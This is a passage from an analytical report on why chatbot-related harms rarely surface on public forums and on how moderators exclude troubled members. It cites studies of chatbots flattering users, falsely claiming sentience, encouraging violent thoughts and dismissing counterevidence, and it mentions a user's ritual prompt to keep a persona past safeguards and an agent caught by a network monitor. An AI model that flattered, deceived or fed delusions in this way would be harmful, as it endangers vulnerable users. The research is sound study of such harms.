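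Volunteers do best when they can compare a suspicious post with others. LessWrong's moderators noticed the posts about conscious chatbots, and r/accelerate's moderators noticed the users they banned, because they kept seeing similar cases. Local norms also help, since an answer on r/AskHistorians can stand out if it doesn't read like the others. Visible mistakes are even easier to recognise because other members can check them. These cues are more reliable for identifying a pattern than for judging one person. A moderator who correctly notices that a forum is receiving more AI-written posts can still misjudge a student whose essay sounds too polished.

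Most of these comparisons are no longer possible when the text is fluent and adapted to the forum and the reader. The Zurich accounts spread their comments thinly, wrote plausible arguments and made personal claims that nobody could check. The malicious update to myNetwork also came with fluent explanations, but Demir and the maintainer could look at the code. Being able to test a claim matters at least as much as how well it is written.

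This distinction also applies to harm to chatbot users themselves. Suppose a woman writes, calmly and in good English, that she has left her job to develop a theory with ChatGPT's help. If ten other people post the same theory in the same phrases that week, a moderator has good reason to suspect that chatbots are encouraging it. If she is the only one, the moderator can't tell whether she is deluded or has made a risky but reasonable decision without seeing her conversations or knowing what she was like before.

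A developer should therefore take a moderator's report of a repeated pattern seriously, but should not treat a lack of reports as a sign that nobody is using its model for careful, tailored deception. Such deception may show up first in technical records that volunteers can't see. Reddit removed most of the Zurich accounts without knowing what they were, and AISI discovered its agent's activity because a security monitor flagged unusual network traffic.

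## Harms that never reach a public forum

A harm appears on a public forum only if someone recognises it, can write about it, wants others to know, uses that forum, and writes a post that other people get to see. Each condition excludes some harms, and a few kinds of harm meet almost none of them. Better software for reading posts can't detect the harms that these conditions exclude.

### From a harm to a post

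Delusions usually fail the first condition, because deluded people do not see that their belief is false. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* compared 95 accounts by people who said a chatbot had harmed them with 90 by relatives, partners, friends and others. Loss of insight (not realising that one is unwell) was 37.9 percentage points more common in the accounts by other people. The researchers point out that relatives may also tend to report the more severe cases. In either case, a forum that collects reports only from users will miss many of the people in most trouble.

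Slower harms are also easy to overlook. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from human contact among the less obvious harms, and describes users who drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Someone who has slept badly for a month may blame work rather than their use of AI.

Even a person in good health can fail to notice discrimination against them. Suppose a chatbot advises women to ask for $5,000 less than men with the same experience when they negotiate a salary. Each woman gets an answer that looks sensible, so she sees no reason to complain. The gap appears only if someone sends the same question many times, changes only the applicant's sex, and compares the averages. Forum members could do this, much as they compared flattering answers in April 2025, but someone would first have to suspect a problem. Harms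 spread thinly across a whole society are even harder to notice from one person's experience, which helps explain why concentration of power did not emerge as a category in the posts that Rowe and colleagues sorted.

The second condition, being able to write, excludes first-hand accounts of the gravest harms. The 185 accounts include four deaths by suicide, all reported second-hand. Such a death reaches a forum only if a bereaved person knows about the conversations and is willing to describe them. People in hospital or in custody can't easily post either. A forensic psychiatrist in California said that chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two of about 30 people she evaluated in one year for violent felony charges (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*).

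Children often depend on adults to report harms, but those adults may not know about them. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital with total insomnia, confusion and delusions of grandeur. After confiscating her phone, they found thousands of messages going back three months, in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, and doctors investigated physical causes, so the chatbot's part in her illness is uncertain. Her parents could not have reported the conversations during those three months because they did not know about them.

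Among the 185 accounts, twelve of the 95 first-hand reports concerned someone under 18, compared with one of the 90 second-hand reports. The numbers are small, but they suggest that parents often don't know about the harm or don't think to tell anyone. ChatGPT has safeguards meant to alert parents when a teenager is at risk of suicide, but Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that they had failed.

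Many adults who recognise a problem would rather not disclose it. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had sought emotional support from AI. Most were already receiving clinical care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year reported relying more on the chatbot and experiencing more harmful behaviour from it than the others. Participants with more serious conditions were also less keen for a chatbot to escalate a crisis. The people with the worst experiences may be the least willing to post about them if they fear that a post would lead to the same kind of intervention.

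Doctors may not hear about these harms either. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, described a 19-year-old man in treatment for psychosis who grew more secretive as he came to spend most evenings alone with an AI system. His parents noticed the secrecy, which would not have been visible to strangers on a forum.

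Reddit lowers this barrier because people can write there under a pseudonym, and some tell strangers what they won't tell their families. Varadarajan and colleagues also searched 3.3 million posts from 33 subreddits, including r/SuicideWatch and r/schizophrenia, and their software flagged 2,008 of them for both AI use and severe distress. The matching was loose, so the number of relevant posts is uncertain.

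The fourth condition is that the person uses the forum in question. Someone in Lagos or São Paulo who gets into trouble with ChatGPT may write about it in a family chat group, in a language no researcher monitors, or not at all. Dai and colleagues found that emotional engagement grew over time in their work on r/ChatGPT, and they cite a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that found the same. This kind of use therefore extends beyond English speakers in rich countries, but most of the reports come from them. Of the 185 accounts, 127 came from North America, three from Asia and one from Africa.

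Finally, a post about a harm may go unnoticed. The r/ChatGPT study left out posts with fewer than two comments, which would have filtered out a frightened message with a single reply as well as spam.

### One poster for every 11,000 users

Few ChatGPT users post on r/ChatGPT. The same study counted 89,346 people who posted there in three years, while ChatGPT's user base approached a billion. Assuming one billion users, roughly one in 11,200 posted.

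Now suppose that a fault in ChatGPT harms 10,000 people, and that they are exactly as likely to post as everyone else. The expected number of posters among them is

10,000 × 89,346 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.89

or about one person. If people decide independently whether to post, there is a 41% chance that none of the 10,000 ever does. And the one who does may write about something else, because the 89,346 includes people who asked about login problems or shared a poem. A harm to a million people would produce 89 posters, or one every twelve days, in a forum that typically gets 107 posts a day.

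People who have been harmed are unlikely to post at exactly the average rate, though. Let *r* be how many times as likely they are to post as other users. The expected number of posters is then 0.89 × *r*, and the results differ enormously:

| How likely the harmed are to post (*r*) | Expected posters if 10,000 people are harmed | Chance that nobody posts | People harmed if ten of them post |
|---|---|---|---|
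| A tenth as likely as others | 0.09 | 91% | about 1.1 million |
| Equally likely | 0.9 | 41% | about 112,000 |
| Ten times as likely | 9 | about 0.01% | about 11,200 |
| A hundred times as likely | 89 | practically none | about 1,120 |

The last column is the most difficult for a regulator. Ten people with the same story could represent a thousand victims or a million, and the regulator can't tell which from the posts. Knowing the denominator would not settle it, because *r* would still be unknown.

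For some experiences *r* is probably well above one. About 3% of the people who posted on r/ChatGPT wrote about attachment or companionship, whereas OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened attachment. Taken at face value, these figures would make attached users about 20 times as likely to post. But the 3% includes people who merely found the chatbot friendly, and OpenAI's estimate covers a single week, so the true factor may be much lower. Someone who gets an absurdly flattering answer may be very likely to post it, since doing so has no downside and gets laughs. For a man who is hiding his conversations from his parents, *r* may be close to zero, unless a relative posts for him.

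The basic rate is approximate. The 89,346 leaves out people whose posts were deleted or removed, so more people tried to post than the study counted. But more people must have used ChatGPT at some point in those three years than use it in a given week, which would make the rate lower. People also post on other forums. These corrections probably all matter less than *r*.

### What other sources can see

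The 185 accounts were submitted between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026 through a form on the website of the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI. The form received 237 responses, and the researchers removed duplicates and those with too little detail. The count of 102 accounts with delusional beliefs is uncertain because the paired raters, who had clinical experience, initially agreed only 71% of the time on whether delusions were present.

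A form can collect the same details from everyone, such as the person's age, the chatbot they used and when the trouble started, whereas a forum post contains only what its writer thought to include. This made it possible to compare sufferers' answers with relatives' and to count consequences, including relationship breakdown in a third of accounts and job loss in 17%. But the questions can also shape the answers. The relatives' form included a direct question about whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or a real person, which may be one reason why belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the delusions.

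The respondents were at least as self-selected as forum members are. People whom a chatbot had helped or not affected had no reason to fill in a form about harm. On a general forum, such people do post, and they can also question doubtful stories in the replies.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, in some cases through family members. The researchers drew up 28 labels for user and chatbot behaviors and used a language model to apply them to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels agreed with those of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

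Over 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. When they disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, though they could be a cause or a result of people talking for longer.

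Forum posts rarely contain this kind of evidence because their writers pick out only a few lines. One user asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite the developer's safeguards, then pasted the message into one conversation after another. A developer would want to know about this, but the user was pleased with the result and had no reason to complain. Another user died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. The log records that conversation, which the user could never have described on a forum.

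The chat-log study does not measure how common such conversations are. Moore and colleagues kept only English-language logs that showed signs of delusion and had no comparison group of unharmed users. They recruited partly through a Bloomberg feature about chatbot delusions. Journalists had investigated some of the cases and confirmed the events in them, so these were checked more thoroughly than the 185 accounts. But many participants came from the Human Line Project, which also collected those accounts, and some had already appeared in the press. The same person could therefore appear in a newspaper, the survey and the chat-log study, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

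Only developers can look at everyone's conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so these percentages come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some users are in both groups.

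Small errors matter a great deal at these rates. Suppose OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,500, or 0.04%. More than half of the 0.07% psychosis estimate would then be false alarms. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its numbers significantly. A harm to 10,000 people out of a billion is one-seventieth the size of the psychosis estimate and could easily be smaller than the measurement error.

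These figures were still in use a year later, when Varadarajan and colleagues cited the 0.15%. By then, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and at unchanged rates the two groups would have grown to about 630,000 and 1.35 million. But OpenAI had also changed its models, so there is little reason to assume the rates stayed the same. Rates may also differ for other developers' products. The 185 accounts included 15 involving Character.AI, eight involving Gemini and seven involving Claude. A forum can also collect complaints about companies that publish no estimates.

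OpenAI's estimates also cover only what appears in the conversation. They can't show whether a user who seemed manic was hospitalized days later, or whether her family had been worried about her long before she used ChatGPT. People also have to read the worst cases, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

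Software can do some of that reading. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had AI models search past conversations for users whose mood got worse, then work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. The method worked across multiple languages and sometimes found faults that users seemed not to have noticed, so it can find harms that the first and fourth conditions keep from reaching a forum.

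However, this method can miss harms that don't lower the user's mood, such as when ChatGPT tells a man he is a prophet and he is delighted. It can also miss harm to other people. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The software flagged the conversation only because the user seemed distressed, which Sheahan called "a fortunate catch". It would have missed a scammer who seemed cheerful, and the victim's account might have appeared first on a forum.

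Health records can include a clinician's diagnosis, which posts and logs lack. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT". Of 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI, the raters judged that 28 were experiencing AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with a chatbot. The other 17 had used AI without apparent ill effect. A worried relative posting on a forum could easily describe patients from the first two groups in much the same words.

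Medical records contain only what staff write down. A Danish team searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. The team found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, according to Moore and colleagues. One of the Danish researchers, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, told Neuroscience News that they were seeing only "the tip of the iceberg". People who never see a psychiatrist can't appear in such a study, but they or their spouses may still post on Reddit.

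A study that combined these sources could resolve more questions than any one of them alone. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, and scientists at Stanford have planned one that will compare patients' chat logs with their medical histories and treatment, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

### Bots, paid posts and campaigns

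Forums also contain reports of things that never happened. Reddit said in 2026 that its automated systems were catching roughly 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, blocking 23 million views of spam and revoking close to two million fake votes, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. It also said users saw 20% less spam in the first three months of the year than in the previous three. These figures count only what Reddit caught, and nobody knows how much it missed. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, acknowledged that better AI had made automated posts harder to tell from human ones, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21*. In April 2026 the site introduced a label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways, but people who run deceptive bots will try to avoid being labeled.

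Fake votes can distort research as well as what members see. The r/ChatGPT study gave popular posts more influence on its topics, but limited that influence by using the logarithm of a post's votes and comments. A post with 1,000 of them therefore counted three times as much as one with ten, rather than a hundred times as much. Someone could still push a topic forward by buying votes, but it would be expensive.

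Any one prolific poster is also unlikely to have skewed the study's results much, since only 32 accounts had posted more than 50 times. But an operator who used a thousand accounts once each could skew them, because those accounts would look like ordinary newcomers, who wrote around half of each day's posts.

Companies have a commercial reason to plant posts. OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both have deals to use Reddit's content, and chatbots often cite it. Brands have responded with stealth marketing written for chatbots to pick up, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). So far the known cases involve praise for products, such as the peptides advertised on r/biohackers. But a company could use the same methods to fabricate reports of injuries caused by a rival's chatbot, or to bury complaints about its own.

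Sincere campaigns can inflate post counts. The people who posted under #keep4o were real and meant what they wrote, but they also encouraged one another to keep posting. An analyst who counts posts will conclude that a campaign of 6,000 people posting ten times each is as large as a harm that 60,000 people mention once. Counting user accounts instead of posts helps, but it is better to check whether the users are describing separate events.

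### When attention rises and harm doesn't

The number of reports can rise while the amount of harm stays the same, even if every report is honest. Suppose a chatbot harms 10,000 people a month and one in 1,000 of them posts about it, making ten posts. Then a newspaper runs an article on the subject. Some victims recognise themselves in it and others feel less ashamed, so one in 250 now posts. The forum gets 40 posts a month instead of ten, although the chatbot still harms 10,000 people a month.

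Dai and colleagues point out that novelty and strong emotion heavily influence what people post about. In their data, r/ChatGPT received about 700 posts a day in the week after GPT-5's release, compared with an average of 125. Changes in subject can also be misleading. Among posts that used the word "bot" or "chatbot", the share discussing the psychological effects of chatbots on people rose from 1% in January 2023 to 24% by November 2025. Some of those writers may have been describing their own lives, and others commenting on the news. A program that counted both as reports of harm would overstate the number of cases.

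Coverage can also lead to imitation. A troubled person may borrow the language of a famous case to describe a different problem, and a hoaxer may copy it for attention. No study has measured how many reports of chatbot harm began this way. But a report prompted by an article can still be true. A woman who had put her brother's behaviour down to stress might read about chatbot delusions, look at his phone and discover from his chats that he has them.

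The order of events can help show whether a jump in posts comes from publicity or from a new fault in a chatbot. Adele Lopez dated the surge in "awakened" chatbots to the start of April 2025, a month before the *Rolling Stone* article, so that article can't have caused it, although forum members may have been copying one another. The dates of the reported events also help. If publicity alone caused the jump, many of the new posts should describe events from long before, whereas a new fault should produce reports of recent trouble.

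Dates of onset can also be misleading. Most of the 86 survey accounts that gave a date placed onset between April and September 2025. This would fit the flattering update and the new memory feature of that April, but the researchers note that it would fit growing use of chatbots equally well. The form also opened only in August 2025, and by then a person whose bad experience was in 2023 was less likely to be looking for a support group.

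Publicity affects what doctors record, as well as what forum members post. The Vanderbilt researchers found that most of their AI psychosis cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But almost 23 of the 40 months they searched were after the release, so a slight majority would be expected even if nothing had changed. More people were also using chatbots by the end of the search period, and a psychiatrist who had read about "AI psychosis" was more likely to ask a patient about ChatGPT and write down the answer.

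## Removing troubled members without telling them why

Moderators can also remove a report of harm after someone posts it. The moderators of r/accelerate banned over 100 people with apparent delusions to protect their discussion forum. Few people would deny their right to do so, but it is less clear what they owed the people they banned. Quiet exclusion means removing or hiding a member without a public notice, an explanation or a referral to help. It spares moderators an argument, but it may leave an unwell person more alone, and it can hide evidence that a developer or regulator needs.

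### Four ways to remove someone

| What the moderator does | What the person finds out | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a post | On Reddit, nothing, unless a moderator tells them | Post again |
| Bans the account and gives the reason | That they are out, and why | Contest the reason or go elsewhere |
| Bans the account without a reason | That they are out | Guess the reason, ask for it or go elsewhere |
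| Shadow bans the account | Nothing | Go on posting, although nobody else sees it |

Deleting a post is often harder for its author to notice than a ban, though it seems the mildest of the four measures. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Of these, 41.8% had not noticed until the survey invitation arrived. Reddit did not notify authors automatically, most subreddits did not either, and the post remained visible on the author's own profile. For an author who doesn't notice, the removal works like a shadow ban on a single post. One respondent was sad that "no one will reply with any help or advice".

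Banning someone without giving a reason withholds information, and a shadow ban also deceives them, since it works only while they wrongly believe that others can read their posts. That deception is defensible when the person is a spammer, who would open a new account on learning of the ban. It is much harder to justify when the person is losing touch with reality. In one of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, a user showed a chatbot counterevidence, including accounts from people the user knew. The chatbot dismissed it and said the user had discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". If that user had found out they were shadow banned, the ban would have seemed to prove the chatbot right.

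### Reasons for keeping quiet

Moderators can't diagnose anyone. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. Her psychiatrists had her medical history and kept her in hospital for a week, but they discharged her with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis" and still hadn't ruled out bipolar disorder. A moderator reading a post from her would not have known that she had also been short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants.

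Moderators are right not to tell a member that he is psychotic, but they can explain a removal without diagnosing him. For example, "We don't host posts about conscious chatbots" describes only the post. Moderators who ban people as "schizoposters", the word 404 Media quoted from the r/accelerate announcement, are already making a kind of diagnosis.

The word also turns an illness into an insult. Forum members who have schizophrenia may need a warning about chatbots more than anyone, and they are unlikely to ask for help from moderators who talk like this. The announcement alerted the public, but it could have done so without the label. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that viewing these cases too medically can obscure how chatbots affect people who are not ill.

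Another worry is that arguing with someone may strengthen their delusion. Harrison Dupré reports in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* that several people still in crisis got into the Human Line Project's support group on the chat platform Discord in its early days. They posted long texts, often written by AI, or argued with other members that their beliefs were true. The group's founder, Etienne Brisson, and Allan Brooks, a moderator who had been through such a crisis himself, said they had most success with people who had already begun to doubt their beliefs. Brooks also gets many emails from people still in crisis who insist that he was never deluded and had been onto something.

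This is a good reason for a moderator not to debate whether a chatbot is alive, but a weaker one for saying nothing, because a moderator can explain the decision once and decline to discuss it further. Saying nothing is also risky, since the person may ask the chatbot why the post disappeared.

Public removal notices can also lead to mockery. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion among people who run forums, one administrator avoided them because people hate being shamed in front of a community. A private message avoids this problem. But public explanations can be useful. On r/AskReddit and r/science, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, compared people who had commented in threads containing a removal explanation with similar people who had not. The first group went on to post more, but their posts were no better. A forum can get much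 of the benefit without singling anyone out by publishing a general rule.

Other members need protection too, and this is the best reason for removing someone, but telling that person why would not make the others any less safe. The Human Line group now interviews applicants by video before admitting them. It also gives relatives their own channel, so that a man whose wife is deep in a delusion doesn't have to read posts by somebody who still half believes in one.

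Finally, a community may choose its members. People who gather to discuss technology have not agreed to care for strangers, and a forum that had to keep everyone would soon be useless. This argument is strong for a hobby forum but weaker for a mental health forum that invites people in distress to post. Even a hobby forum's right to remove someone doesn't include a right to mislead them about it.

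### What the excluded person may lose

Someone removed from a forum may spend even more time with the chatbot. Pierre and colleagues suggest that becoming immersed in a chatbot to the exclusion of other people may be a warning sign of psychosis, partly because friends and relatives are more likely than a chatbot to challenge a false belief. Their patient's chatbot told her, "You're not crazy." A forum of sceptical strangers could be one of the few places where a person like her would hear disagreement.

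People on a forum could also laugh at a troubled member. Nobody knows how many of those banned from r/accelerate had family or friends around them, or whether replies on the forum had ever helped them. A ban with an explanation also ends the contact, but the moderator can use the explanation to suggest someone else to talk to.

Wrongful bans are a separate problem. If the r/accelerate moderators were right nine times out of ten, they still banned about ten people wrongly. These could include a novelist trying out a character, a religious believer, or someone whose theory is unusual but sound. Nobody has measured how often moderators make this mistake or whom it affects most. In the survey by Jhaver and colleagues, 37% of respondents did not understand why their post was removed, but the researchers didn't check whether the removals were justified. Deluded people will appeal too, and at greater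 length, but moderators who never hear from the people they ban can't find out which decisions were wrong.

The excluded person may also join a group that confirms the belief. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* describes online "spiral" communities that share a vocabulary, a style of posting and "considerable and increasing levels of mutual validation". It relies on Adele Lopez's essay for this, so it doesn't add independent evidence. Some people probably belong to such groups before they are banned, and those who are given a polite explanation can join one as easily as those who aren't.

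### Evidence on explanations and appeals

In Jhaver and colleagues' survey, 39.7% of respondents said they had received an explanation for the removal of their post. They were more likely than the others to consider the removal fair, and somewhat more likely to expect to post again. People who had spent longer writing a post considered its removal less fair. Only 8% had spent more than ten minutes, whereas a person with a grand theory may have spent months. The respondents were also mostly men and mostly under 25. Moderators may explain the clearest violations most often, and those removals would seem fairer even without an explanation.

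A second paper, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), examined behaviour using a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. According to the abstract, reproduced in *Transparency in moderation really matters*, offering explanations reduced the odds that moderators would remove a person's later posts. Explanations from people had no significant advantage over those from bots, so a saved message may work as well as a personal letter for ordinary violations.

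More recent research by Shan and Qiu, described in Alsup's *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (2026), had similar results. Shan and Qiu followed about 10,000 Reddit users in 40 subreddits. Users broke fewer rules after having a post removed, especially if they had received an explanation or guidelines. Alsup contrasts removing posts with banning users, which often causes resentment and defiance.

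Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), who ran the largest study, are more cautious about long explanations. In *Who, Why, and How*, they analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 and estimated how likely each person was to keep breaking rules or to withdraw, meaning that their posting dropped unusually sharply. Withdrawal was most likely after a message from a shared "modteam" account and least likely after one from a bot. The researchers think a shared account makes an appeal seem impossible because it is not clearly a person or a machine.

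Longer messages were associated with more repeat violations, and this link was over four times as steep for harmful or illegal content as for account problems. Moderators may write more to the people who worry them most, so the longer messages may not have caused the violations. The study can't show whether moderators should explain removals at all, because Zhou and colleagues identified removals through the public comments that explained them, which left silent removals out of the data.

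Wikipedia offers the best evidence on temporary bans that can be appealed. Its moderators must tell a blocked editor the reason for the block and how long it will last, and the editor can contest it on a personal discussion page. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 editors after their first block, typically for personal attacks or disruptive editing. Within six months, 30% had left the community and 38.5% had broken the rules again.

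Longer blocks drove more people away without reducing repeat offences. Editors reoffended more if they considered the block unfair and less if they apologised. They were far less likely to reoffend if a moderator shortened their block. Moderators may have shortened blocks for people they expected to behave, but the results still suggest that whether a block seems fair matters more than how severe it is.

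### What banned communities do next

Research on migration mostly covers whole communities, many of them devoted to hatred or conspiracy theories. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) cites two earlier studies of Reddit's mass subreddit bans, which found that about 20% of affected accounts went inactive after the 2015 bans and around 15% of affected users left the site for good after the "Great Ban" of 2020. *The Great Ban* (2024) examined 13,963 users who stayed on Reddit and found that a minority became much more abusive.

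Some members who leave also get worse. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) followed two communities from Reddit to Voat, a site with looser rules. The average share of toxic comments rose from 28% to 36% among followers of a conspiracy theory and from 25% to 35% in a group that mocked fat people. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) lists similar cases, including two independent forums that grew rapidly after Reddit banned r/incels.

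These studies don't all agree. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) found that people banned from Twitter were five times as active on Gettr, a rival site, as people who used both. The two groups posted similar content on Gettr, and those who used both sites were more abusive on Twitter. Perhaps only the most committed users move after a ban, so their heavy posting doesn't show that the ban made them more committed. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) also stresses how much the effects vary between communities.

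Banning a forum can also lead people to seek help. Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, studied r/exredpill, a forum for people trying to leave anti-feminist movements. After Reddit banned the forums of two such movements, activity on r/exredpill was 88.4% higher in one case and 64.5% higher in the other than a statistical model predicted without the bans. Quarantining a forum, which hides it from searches and puts a warning in front of it, had little effect. Russo and colleagues suggest steering people towards supportive communities when a ban is coming.

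That study may not support banning people with delusions, because Reddit had closed the places where members reinforced one another's beliefs. A moderator who bans one person from r/accelerate removes them from a place where others disagree with them, and the person can still use the chatbot and take part in any "spiral" community.

### Rule-breakers and people who are unwell

The people in these studies had broken rules, and most of them could understand the rules and choose to follow them. Someone with a delusion may understand the explanation and still think it is part of a plot, or believe that their own message is too important for any rule to apply. Findings about tone and fairness may still help early on, when the person has doubts, but they are a poor guide to dealing with someone who is manic and hasn't slept for three days.

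The outcomes differ too. Zhou and colleagues counted anyone who stopped posting as having withdrawn, but an unwell person who goes silent may have recovered, gone into hospital or moved to a worse forum. None of the studies measured anyone's health. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to platforms with more vulnerable users, for whom the consequences of moderation are probably more severe.

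Communities that promote eating disorders are a closer comparison. Gerrard's 2018 study, which Zhou and colleagues cite, describes how their members evaded platforms' hashtag restrictions by leaving out the usual tags. Restrictions may therefore make people who want to keep discussing a harmful practice harder to find, even for those who want to help them. Banning certain words about conscious chatbots could have a similar effect. The comparison is imperfect because members of those communities were looking for one another, while someone with a private theory may want everyone to read it.

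The Human Line group has worked with people who had AI-associated delusions. Brooks told Harrison Dupré that some members relapse, leave and return within days. Moderators contact them to say they can come back, and some then sit in on meetings with camera and microphone off until they notice how alike the stories are. This is the organisers' own account, without a comparison group, and they know most about the people who returned. But it shows that a community can keep a troubled person out for a time and still stay in touch.

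### The evidence that disappears with the posts

Banning someone doesn't in itself remove what they wrote, but moderators often do both. The r/ChatGPT study by Dai and colleagues excluded both removed posts and posts by the subreddit's moderators, so its data would also have left out a public warning like the one on r/accelerate. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), which draws on interviews about moderation, notes more generally that a lack of transparency limits what experts and the public can tell platforms about the platforms' mistakes.

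Removing posts can hide a trend completely. Suppose a forum receives ten posts a week about conscious chatbots, and its moderators remove one. Then a new version of the chatbot comes out and the number rises to 40 a week, but the moderators now recognise the pattern and remove 32. Somebody counting the visible posts would see nine a week before the release and eight after it, although the true number had quadrupled. Alert moderators make their forum look healthier from outside, so a researcher comparing forums could conclude that the forum whose moderators noticed most had the smallest problem.

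Visible posts also let people find one another. After a relative spent three weeks in hospital, Brisson searched Reddit for similar stories and wrote to the people who had posted them. He told Michigan Public that he sent about 25 messages in the first week and received around ten replies, with accounts that included six deaths or hospitalisations. The support group grew out of that search. If moderators had removed those posts before he looked, he could not have found the people who wrote them.

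Jhaver and colleagues point out that Reddit only hides removed posts from public view, and that people who have already taken part in the discussion can still open them. Moderators could therefore help reconstruct what happened, if the site's rules allowed it.

Leaving everything up for researchers would be a bad solution. A woman who recovers may be horrified to find that her messages to a god she believed was inside a machine are still online under a name her colleagues know. Her interest in having them deleted should outweigh a researcher's interest in reading them. The forum can delete the messages and still record that it removed posts of this kind.

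### Alternatives to quiet exclusion

A private message is the easiest option. It can state the rule, avoid any diagnosis and suggest where to find help. The evidence favours a short text. Naming a person or an address for replies makes sense, since a shared account seems to discourage people. Someone who believes machines are sending him signs should probably hear from a human, even though bots did well in the Reddit studies.

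A link to another person's story may work better than a counterargument. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer who thought he and ChatGPT were teaching AI models to feel empathy, began to doubt this when he saw Brooks describe very similar conversations on CNN. No study has tested sending such a link to people with delusions, and some would surely reply angrily or with long attempts at proof. Georgia Tech's profile of Jhaver, *Cleaning Up the Community*, asks whether volunteers should have to write explanations at all, though a template would spare them some of the writing.

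**A referral to a support group** offers the human contact that a ban takes away. The Human Line group had nearly 200 members when Harrison Dupré wrote about it, with several calls a week and channels for sufferers and relatives. It doesn't claim to provide therapy, and its screening can exclude people still in crisis, who may be the ones a moderator has banned. A doctor, a relative or an emergency line is a better first suggestion for them. The group may be more useful later, or to a worried family member who finds the posts.

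The group's moderators say that scientific delusions are sometimes easier to dislodge than spiritual ones, because somebody can show that the equations are wrong. A moderator who refers members with both kinds of delusion to the group may therefore see different results.

**A time-limited ban with an appeal** makes sense because an episode can end. Pierre and colleagues' patient no longer had delusions when she left hospital after seven days. A permanent ban imposed that week would have continued to punish her after the delusions ended. But she relapsed three months later, after stopping her medication and returning to long conversations with ChatGPT. The end of a ban therefore does not prove recovery, and moderators can judge only whether a returning member's new posts follow the rules.

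An appeal also gives the novelist and the unorthodox mathematician a way back. A second moderator should handle it, because the first has already decided. This takes more time than any of the other options, and on a team of two it may be impossible.

An anonymous tally doesn't help the person removed, but it preserves the warning signal for others. For each removal, moderators would record the week, the chatbot named, the kind of belief, any phrase they had seen before and what they did. They would publish only totals and the number of posts reviewed, leaving out names, quotations and any group small enough to identify someone. The r/accelerate announcement was a crude tally of this kind, without dates, products or a definition.

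A tally can rise just because moderators have become more vigilant, and it can count one person with five accounts five times. Reddit moderators would also need to know whether the rule against using non-public information elsewhere applies to tallies. Even so, a tally with a fixed definition would have shown the rise from ten posts to 40, which was not apparent from the visible posts.

The four measures work best together, since each does something the others can't. A small team that can manage only two should choose the message and the tally, because they take minutes and between them reduce the two main harms of quiet exclusion. Moderators should reserve shadow bans for spam.

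### One case, from first post to follow-up

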